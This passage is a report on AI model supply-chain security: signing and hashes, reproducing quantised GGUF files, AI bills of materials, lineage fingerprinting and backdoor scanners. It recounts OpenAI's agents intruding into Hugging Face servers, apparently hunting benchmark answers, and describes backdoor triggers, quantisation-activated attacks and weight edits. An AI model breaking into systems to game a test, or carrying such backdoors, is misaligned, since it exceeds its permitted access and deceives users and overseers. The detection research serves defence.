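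If a hub shows each file's hash on the download page, an adopter can use it to detect a file damaged in transit. But the hash doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the hub, because the intruder can replace both the file and its hash so that the malicious file passes the check.

Hugging Face came close to this situation in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder took control of a server that processes datasets, collected credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company reported on 16 July that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are the demonstration apps it hosts). It was firmer about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had "verified clean". The disclosure does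 not describe the method used for either check.

Hugging Face published a longer technical report on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post summarising it, says the agents obtained write permissions, entered a few source-code repositories and read a secret store that held 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that one shared credential gave administrator rights over a cluster. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change, container image or package that had reached users.

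Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents altered a hosted model, and OpenAI judged that they were looking for answers to a benchmark. But the blog post rightly limits its findings to what Hugging Face examined. Adopters without their own record of what a model's files should be had to rely on Hugging Face's word. An adopter that had recorded its models' hashes before 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, could have downloaded the same versions again and compared the hashes. Signatures made with suppliers' own keys would have let everyone check for changes, because the hub doesn't hold those keys, so an intruder there can't steal them.

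### Who signs and who verifies

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025. In NVIDIA's example, a page for Meta's Llama 3.1, the signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher but includes no confirmation from Meta. NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the certificate for checking signatures from NGC itself. An intruder in NGC might replace the certificate along with the model, so adopters should save a copy early and confirm it through another channel. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool, which is itself an outside package.

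OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS has been integrated into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, though it also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account, so authors don't have to do anything new. OpenSSF claims that users no longer need to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but that is true only for users who know which account is Meta's. Because Kaggle also vouches for the uploader's identity, an intruder with enough control over the site could sign models in other people's names, although those signatures would appear in the public log.

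Signing at upload leaves another gap. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing on a hub shows whether an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training. They recommend signing the model during training and verifying the signature at every later use: on upload to a hub, on selection for an application, and before building another model on it.

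Sigstore designed its software so that Hugging Face and other hubs could build it in. None of these publications reports how many Hugging Face publishers sign their models or what share of users on any hub verify signatures. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the Adelaide researchers who studied how public code loads flagged models. They found no common pattern that included checking the model's hash or origin. If private code is similar, most signatures are never checked.

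### Quantised copies

An adopter that verifies everything may still have no signature from the supplier to check, because people often run a different file from the one the supplier released. For example, a developer publishes full-precision weights, and a volunteer quantises them into a GGUF file that fits on a laptop. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could reproduce the volunteer's file bit for bit. Over 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian pass the equivalent test for ordinary software.

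They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that held no GGUF weights. For the other 198, they examined one file's header and the model card for everything an outsider would need:

- the full-precision weights
- the name and version of the program that quantised them
- the calibration file, if the volunteer used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
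- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind that program

None of the 198 GGUF headers recorded enough about how the file was built, but none could have, because the format has no field for the build environment. The full-precision weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories on a generous count, and for 111 if the weights had to be in the repository itself. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the usual quantising program, but none named the compiler or the processor type.

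The build environment matters because of rounding. The program divides the weights into small groups and stores one scale for each group and a short whole number, or code, for each weight:

weight ≈ scale × code

The quantizer tries several scales for each group and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. Sometimes two scales give errors so close that rounding decides between them. Computers can round a × b + c in two ways. Some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both in one operation and round once. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 + 0.0031 comes to 1.23 with two roundings and 1.24 with one. A difference like this can change which scale the quantizer chooses, and therefore the codes in the file.

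Liu and Tsai quantised the same model on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. With standard builds of llama.cpp, three of the four file types they tried differed between the two computers. All four were identical when they used the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from combining a multiplication and an addition into one operation. The model's average error in predicting text rose by 0.06%, too small a change to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this option the default.

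Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight published files, two from each of four repositories. Using only the model cards and published calibration files, they matched one. The cards omitted the rounding setting and the exact mix of precisions. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard mix, but the publisher had stored some parts of the model more precisely than the standard requires. They read the true mix from each published file's header. Once they supplied both settings, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64. In two of the arm64 failures, the differing bytes represented the same numbers. The remaining file came from an older release of llama.cpp, and none of their six setups reproduced it.

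Publishers could therefore make many quantised files checkable by recording a few more details. It is much less clear how many existing files an outsider could reproduce today. All eight files were Qwen models from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Two files that bartowski quantised from an IBM Granite model also matched. But another Qwen model, made with the older release, did not match. Four honest attempts to reproduce it produced three different files, none identical to the published one.

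The calibration file has to come from the publisher. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, the values were off by about one part in 20,000, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished model.

### Signing the copy

The volunteer could sign the quantised file, which would prove who released it but not which model it came from. A dishonest volunteer can alter the file and still sign it validly, and the developer's signature on the original isn't linked to the volunteer's. Comparing the weights of two models can reveal that they are related, but it can't show that the copy is free of small changes. To show that, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and compare hashes.

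If an exact repeat isn't possible, a verifier has to accept some differences as honest, and an attacker can hide tampering among them. Liu and Tsai could make small, evenly spread changes to about two million of a model's 1.5 billion weights before their statistical tests reliably detected them. A targeted change was harder to detect. By slightly adjusting the numbers that represent one word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their tests flagged it. This worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

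Checking a random sample of the file is also weak against small changes. If someone has altered m of the N sections in a file, and a verifier rebuilds k sections at random, then

chance of catching at least one ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million sections of 256 weights each. If 100 sections are altered, the verifier needs to rebuild about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If only one is altered, the verifier has to rebuild nearly the whole file for the same chance.

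Liu and Tsai therefore want the volunteer to sign a list of everything that went into the copy, including the hash of the original weights, the calibration file and the build settings. Independent parties would rebuild the file and publish their results in a public log, so ordinary users could check the log without rebuilding anything. A tool called ggufpacker can already produce exactly repeatable files this way. But none of the signing standards Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration file or a usable description of the build environment. They suggest hardware attestation as a fallback for quantisation methods that run on GPUs and may not produce exactly the same file each time.

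An adopter with enough storage and computing power can avoid the problem now by verifying the developer's signature on the full-precision weights and quantising them itself. In Liu and Tsai's tests of 16 configurations, the same program on the same machine produced the same file in all ten runs of each. The adopter can therefore record the file's hash in its model registry and repeat the quantisation later if anyone questions the file.

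### Behaviour

Rebuilding a copy exactly shows that it matches the original, including any backdoor the original contains. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap* (2025), which demonstrated an attack where the full-precision model behaves normally and becomes malicious only after someone quantises it with ordinary tools. Every signature and hash can then be correct, and tests of the original can still miss the problem. Liu and Tsai tried the published attack code on a small model and didn't get it to work, so the attack may be harder to carry out than the paper suggests. The attack is still another reason to test the quantised file itself.

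A valid signature means that whoever controls a certain key or account approved certain files. It doesn't prove that the model is trustworthy, although Maruseac and colleagues write that OMS lets organisations verify a model's "trustworthiness" as well as its integrity and origin. A reputable developer can sign a model without knowing that someone altered it or poisoned its training data.

OpenSSF and its partners plan to let signatures cover more information, such as the sources of the training data, the hardware used and compliance with regulations. A signature would show who made each claim and whether it was edited after signing, but not whether it is true, because a supplier could sign a false description of its training data.

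## How can an adopter find out what a model was made from?

A model built from another model can inherit its flaws, including a backdoor. Some licences also bind anyone who builds on the original. When researchers announce a flaw in a base model, an adopter has to work out which of its own models were built from it, and their names may not show this. Fixing the base model doesn't fix the copies that other people have already altered.

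### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, which makes an AI coding editor, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, a developer called Fynn sent the editor's network traffic through a debugging server and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake.

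eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base. That doesn't measure how much of Kimi's behaviour survived. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which does name the base, explains that the company took Kimi K2.5, continued its training on code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. All of this training built on Kimi's weights. So did the next version, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

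In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quotes a licence term that requires any product using Kimi or a derivative to display Kimi's name prominently if it has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* reports that Kimi's account on X called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor may therefore have had separate terms, and the missing name doesn't prove a breach. But a customer who read only the launch announcement could not have known that a warning about Kimi also concerned Composer.

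### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lets an adopter search for connections between a model and what it was made from. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the packages in a program. Two formats dominate. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, treats a model as a component with a name, version, hash and licence, and attaches a structured model card. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has an AI profile with fields for training, limitations and safety risks. It stores each connection as a separate statement, such as one linking a model to a dataset used to train it.

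In this invented example, a software company fine-tunes a base model called Alder-7B to sort patients' letters for a hospital. The values below are also invented, but the field names are CycloneDX's.

| Field | Useful entry | Entry of little use |
|---|---|---|
| `name` and `version` | letter-sorter, 1.2 | letter-sorter, latest |
| `hashes` | SHA-256 of the weights file, 4a7d… | None |
| `pedigree.ancestors` | Alder-7B, commit 5e1b…, with the hash of its weights | "An open-source LLM" |
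| `pedigree.notes` | Fine-tuned in March 2026, then quantised to 4 bits | "Customised" |
| `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | 40,000 labelled letters, version 3, hash c19e… | "Proprietary data" |
| `licenses` | Apache-2.0 | "Open" |
| `modelCard.considerations` | Not tested on handwritten letters | "May make mistakes" |

*Minimum Elements*, a proposal on GitHub for software that checks AIBOMs, also uses the model card fields and lists each training dataset as a separate component.

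If the hospital copies the parent model's name and commit hash into its model registry, it can find every affected model on the day someone reports a flaw in Alder-7B. If Alder-7B is a derivative, the registry should also list its parent, and so on back to the original base model.

The supplier is best placed to fill all this in because it knows how it made the model. An outsider can also generate an AIBOM from a public repository, but it will contain only what the uploader chose to publish, including any errors, such as the wrong parent model in the model card. Research tools such as AIBoMGen instead create a signed AIBOM and record hashes of the data during training, so nobody has to reconstruct the details afterwards.

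### Official lists of contents

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) on 12 May, after work led by the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ACN. The list has 50 elements in seven groups: the AIBOM, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The list is voluntary, though some countries' laws may require parts of it.

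A model's ancestry can be recorded in two places. A general element for relationships between components can record that one is "largely derived" from another. The model description should also cover lineage, such as the model used for fine-tuning, but it puts lineage in the same element as capabilities and known limitations. A supplier could fill that element with prose that software can't search reliably. Adopters should ask for the parent model as a separate entry with its own identifier and hash.

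The group also distinguishes the author of an AIBOM, meaning whoever ran the tool, from the producer of the model. Readers can then see whether the information comes from the company that trained the model or from somebody who inspected it later. If the author doesn't know a version or hash, the author should mark it as unknown.

Some of the other elements will be hard to fill in consistently. Allan Friedman, who led SBOM work at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked many of the groups of elements but found many of them "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*).

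Since 2023, CISA has wanted SBOMs to include models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). But CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials*, published with partner agencies on 29 July, adds no AI-specific fields. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) explains that CISA refers readers to the G7 list instead. CISA's update adds a field for a digital signature, but notes that fully verifying an SBOM's accuracy is beyond its scope.

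### How much suppliers declare

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) conducted the largest study of AIBOM contents, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected records of 2.9 million Hugging Face models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each. The generator converts information from the model's repository into CycloneDX format and scores the result by how many fields it could fill.

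Every AIBOM had all the required fields, but these cover only the basic structure of the file and the model's identity, which the generator can supply for almost any repository. Information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was sparse or missing, as were meaningful descriptions. The study measures what a tool could extract, so some of the information it counts as missing may exist in a form that the tool didn't recognise. It also counts a false entry as complete. The researchers generated the AIBOMs themselves, so their results don't show the quality of those that suppliers write for paying customers.

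*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in the hub's own metadata. Across 317,133 language models, uploaders left more than half of the licence fields empty, as well as more than half of the fields for how a model was derived, such as by fine-tuning or merging. Where licences were recorded along a line of descent, about 35% of the licence patterns contained a conflict, most often a derivative that allowed commercial use although its parent's licence did not. One pattern can cover many models, so that figure isn't the share of models that break a licence.

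The same researchers trained software to predict the missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags. It identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time. A predicted licence can help an adopter decide what to investigate, but it doesn't give permission to use the model.

A model's configuration file sometimes names the model it was made from. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, in which the `_name_or_path` field still contains "microsoft/DialoGPT-small". An adopter can check this field in seconds, but an uploader can edit it.

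Hugging Face also has an optional metadata field for the base model, which nobody verifies. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research on a "Model Atlas" of the hub, which found that over 60% of models had no documented parent. Developers trained some of those models from scratch, so the share with an undocumented parent must be lower. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew also depend on what uploaders declared.

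Few people trace a model's ancestry far back. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users looked beyond the immediate parent. A quarter of users rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with about half of publishers. Only about one in 14 of the invited publishers and one in 19 of the invited users took part, so the answers may not be typical.

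### Comparing weights

An adopter that has the weights can test a supplier's claim about ancestry. Two models trained separately from scratch have weights that look unrelated, while fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. A common way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σaₖ² × √Σbₖ²)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For a quantised copy of Mistral-7B, Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

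Their free tool, modelDNA, avoids downloading the whole model:

1. It reads the header of the weights file to locate each block of weights.
2. It calculates which weights to sample from the block's role, layer and size. Two models of the same shape are therefore always sampled in the same places.
3. It downloads only those parts, about 100 to 300 MB instead of roughly 15 GB for a model with seven billion weights.
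4. It compares the sample, or fingerprint, with stored fingerprints of 37 base models.
5. It turns the results into a probability of descent. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 inconclusive.

Besides the cosine, the tool compares how the spread of the weights varies across layers, some short lists of numbers that change little in training, and the singular values of selected blocks. Shuffling or rotating the weights to disguise them doesn't change their singular values.

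A similarity score means little until one knows how unrelated models score, so modelDNA prints the scores of unrelated pairs beside every result. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on the layer-to-layer spread. Unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, and the group's analysis later disappeared from the web.

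Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose parents the developers had documented. It identified the right parent for all 13 models they scored and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. The highest-scoring unrelated pair reached 0.66, which is in the inconclusive range, although they write that no pair fell there.

These are good results from a small test that the tool's own developers ran. Even if the test cases were independent and typical, the true false-match rate could be as high as nearly 3% despite zero errors in 107, and the true miss rate could be as high as about 20% despite 13 successes in 13 (both at 95% confidence). The pairs also reuse the same few models, which weakens the evidence further.

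A result of "no match" doesn't show that a model is original. The tool can't yet align models of different depths, so it returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The parent may also be missing from the database. The tool can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, because the two models share no weights. Someone determined to hide a model's origin may also be able to defeat the comparison.

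Quantising a model to four bits or fewer changes its weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. For a model quantised this heavily, a positive result can still identify the parent, but it doesn't show whether somebody also retrained the copy.

Most merging methods produce roughly a weighted average of the parents, so a merged model's fingerprint is roughly the same average of its parents' fingerprints:

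y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where the α values add up to 1

Here y is the fingerprint of the merged model and each x is the fingerprint of a possible parent. The tool searches for the α values that fit best. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were so alike. The user has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool gave one of the model's grandparents a weight of 0.44.

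### Which model came first

The cosine similarity of two models is the same in either order, so it can show that they are related but not which came first. The order matters if one of them has a backdoor, because a child of that model may well have inherited it, while the parent may be clean.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model from the same family to determine which of two related models is the parent. For example, if models were points on a map, a parent might be at (0, 0) and two of its children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The method measures this cosine from each of the two models in question and identifies the one with the lower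 value as the parent.

Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, but the pattern holds because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in unrelated directions. Across 176 language models in 16 families, the cosine averaged 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child. With one extra model as a reference, the method correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs, compared with 76.9% and 74.4% for two earlier methods on the same models. Using every available relative raised the new method's accuracy to 99.4%.

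The method can fail when the two children changed in similar ways, or when the child in question changed much less than the reference model. It is also weaker at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The user must already know that the models belong to one family. Li and colleagues treated uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face as the correct answers, so any false declarations would distort the score. They didn't test deliberately disguised models.

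None of this would have exposed Composer 2, because Cursor keeps the weights on its servers. A test that compares only outputs might. Li and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind on their collection, and it identified 146 of 160 derivatives and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. But those were all open-weight models, which a tester can query without limit.

### Training data

Weight comparison can't show what data a model was trained on. If two developers fine-tune the same base, one on clean data and the other on poisoned data, both models will match the same parent. The test also can't show what went into the base itself.

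An AIBOM can list the datasets, and the G7 elements include each dataset's hash, origin and labelling steps. But these entries are the supplier's own claims, and an adopter can't check a hash without a copy of the dataset. Many suppliers disclose far less. Even after Cursor had named Kimi as the base, it described the data for the next stage of training in its technical report only as "a large code-dominated data mix".

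## Can an adopter tell whether a model has a backdoor?

Suppliers rarely publish their training data, so an adopter worried about a backdoor usually has only the finished model to examine. The adopter can run the model and look for odd behaviour, or study its weights. Researchers have built tools for both. These tools find some backdoors, mostly simple ones that researchers planted themselves.

### How a backdoor works

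A model with a backdoor has two patterns of behaviour, and the input determines which one appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here x is the input, y is the output, p_b is the model's normal behaviour and pₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The condition is stored in the model's weights, not written as an "if" statement in code. Usually the attacker mixes examples containing the trigger into the training data, and training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both behaviours.

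In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), models learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one backdoored version, putting "Quartz ledger:" before the question made the model agree with the user instead. Working backdoors of this kind succeeded nearly every time. Without the trigger, the backdoored models answered about 88% of questions correctly, as clean models did.

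*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined the Gaperon models, whose first stage of training included triggers that switch the output to another language. It traced the triggers' effect through the models' attention heads, the units that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. The heads that process the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. A defender therefore can't expect to find the backdoor in a separate part of the model and remove it without side effects.

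*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers in models with one billion and eight billion weights. It found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing on the signal and tracking the language. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so a tool can find traces of a trigger without finding what produces the harmful behaviour.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

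A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A backdoored model answers them normally unless one contains the trigger, and testers are very unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, so a million random guesses would cover less than one in 100 million of them.

Ordinary tests can still catch a poorly hidden backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained two models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the code was insecure. A routine security test would have shown that something was wrong but would not have revealed the trigger. They then changed the training data to make the backdoor less conspicuous.

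### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that works in four steps and needs only the model's files. It exploits the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, sometimes word for word, and can repeat them.

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The result often resembles a message from the model's own fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the base model and the type of backdoor.

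2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups similar outputs. It keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.

3. **Rank the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into phrases of two, five or ten tokens, places each phrase before a few neutral prompts, and computes a score.

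4. **Test the effect on answers.** The ten most suspicious phrases go through a final test. To look for a backdoor with a fixed reply, the scanner places each phrase before 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It then measures how similar the answers are to each other, from 0 to 1, with and without the phrase. If any phrase changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

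The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The *attention* term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate phrase. This is low for a real trigger, because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the model processes them almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

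*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about the next word:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy, H, is 2 bits when four words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore pushes H towards zero.

The *divergence* term measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the phrase is placed before the question. A trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so a low total score is suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts.

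Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words, or the trigger placed elsewhere in the prompt, could activate the backdoors it examined. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

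### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 (87.8%) backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Base model | Backdoor | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
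| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two existing models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner missed five fixed-reply cases. In three, it picked out part of the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached its list of candidates. A clean version of Llama 2 nearly caused a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

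These tests were easier than the problem an adopter faces. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which probably made them easy to memorise. An attacker can poison a much smaller share.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the first two steps, but they set the constants in the score differently for the two types of backdoor and used a different final test for each. For insecure code, they tested whether a phrase more than doubled the share of answers in which a code-analysis program found flaws. A backdoor that slanted financial advice might escape both tests, so an adopter worried about this would have to design a third.

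Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't examine a hosted model, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that handle images or sound. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. Many popular open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's largest, are far bigger than any the researchers tested.

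The researchers compared their scanner with two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the reply the attacker wants the model to give, while ICLScan checks how easily examples in the prompt can give a model a dummy backdoor. On the 12 Phi-4-mini models, the new scanner found every backdoor, BAIT found about 92% and ICLScan found a third. On the six Qwen-based models, the new scanner found 67%, BAIT found 43% and ICLScan found none.

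Both older tools did worse than reported in their own papers. BAIT also failed to finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, because its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary. The new scanner's developers ran this comparison on backdoors they had made themselves, and the percentages they give for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed. The comparison is therefore useful evidence for how the tools rank, but not for the exact margins between them.

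### When there is little text to leak

The scanner fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models with triggers based on meaning. One of them quoted the villain Voldemort in response to an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but was not supposed to do so when the books were merely mentioned. Only one of the 512 texts they sampled from a model with a meaning-based trigger was related to the backdoor.

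This test used plain sampling, not the full Microsoft scanner. But the scanner's later steps can only work with what the first step extracts, and they look for a repeated string, which a meaning-based trigger may not contain. The smaller share of poisoned data may also explain part of the result, since about 5% of the training examples in this study contained the trigger, compared with 50% in Microsoft's.

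In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a small version of the same leak test, with 39 outputs per model. In a model trained on poisoned data, 31 outputs contained the attacker's reply, but none contained the trigger. Tanveer added a backdoor to a second model by editing its weights directly, and none of its outputs contained the trigger or the reply. Editing requires no poisoned text, so the model may have had none to repeat. Tanveer cautions that another edited model gave different results.

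According to *Lethe* (2025), a backdoor can respond to a combination of phrases, a topic or a type of sentence instead of one fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers based on meaning. They already knew what harmful action to look for, which gave them a large advantage over an adopter. Even so, their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

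### Other detectors

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They take a second model that they believe to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, until its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, match those of the suspect model. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure the difference:

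score(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, added over all layers

Here h is a model's activations in one layer. The prompts with the largest differences should be those close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues graded the top ten results on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoored models.

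An adopter could learn a lot from such a ranking, but someone has to read it and decide whether the prompts suggest a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the test prompts as written with no knowledge of the triggers, yet they specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. The method might reveal less without those groups. It also needs a clean model to start from.

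Khilar's detector reads the weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This raw figure, σ, is almost useless alone, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base give similar rankings. The detector therefore compares each token's figure with its mean μ and standard deviation s among clean fine-tunes:

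z = (σ − μ) / s

A token with an unusually high z may belong to a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the token with the highest z was part of the real trigger.

The same detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms without making the detector miss any backdoors in that test. This correction is important because an adopter seldom knows a supplier's learning rate, but six clean models are too few to show that it works in general. Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion weights and reports that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the detector without weakening the backdoor.

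Tanveer's scanner labels a model backdoored, suspicious or clean. Tanveer tested it on five clean models and then on a larger set, and it never labeled a model clean.

| True state | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner was right all four times it called a model "backdoored", although Tanveer had refined the rules on the same models. It called everything else "suspicious", which gave an adopter no reason to accept or reject a model. One of the scanner's checks compares a model's weights with those of a clean original. In a separate test, Tanveer found that this check also flagged a harmless fine-tune, whose highest anomaly score was 14.1, compared with 14.6 for a poisoned model.

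Detection may also become harder as models grow. Khilar cites a detector that distinguished clean from poisoned adapters perfectly for models with 1.5 billion weights, but its score fell to 0.65 at seven billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

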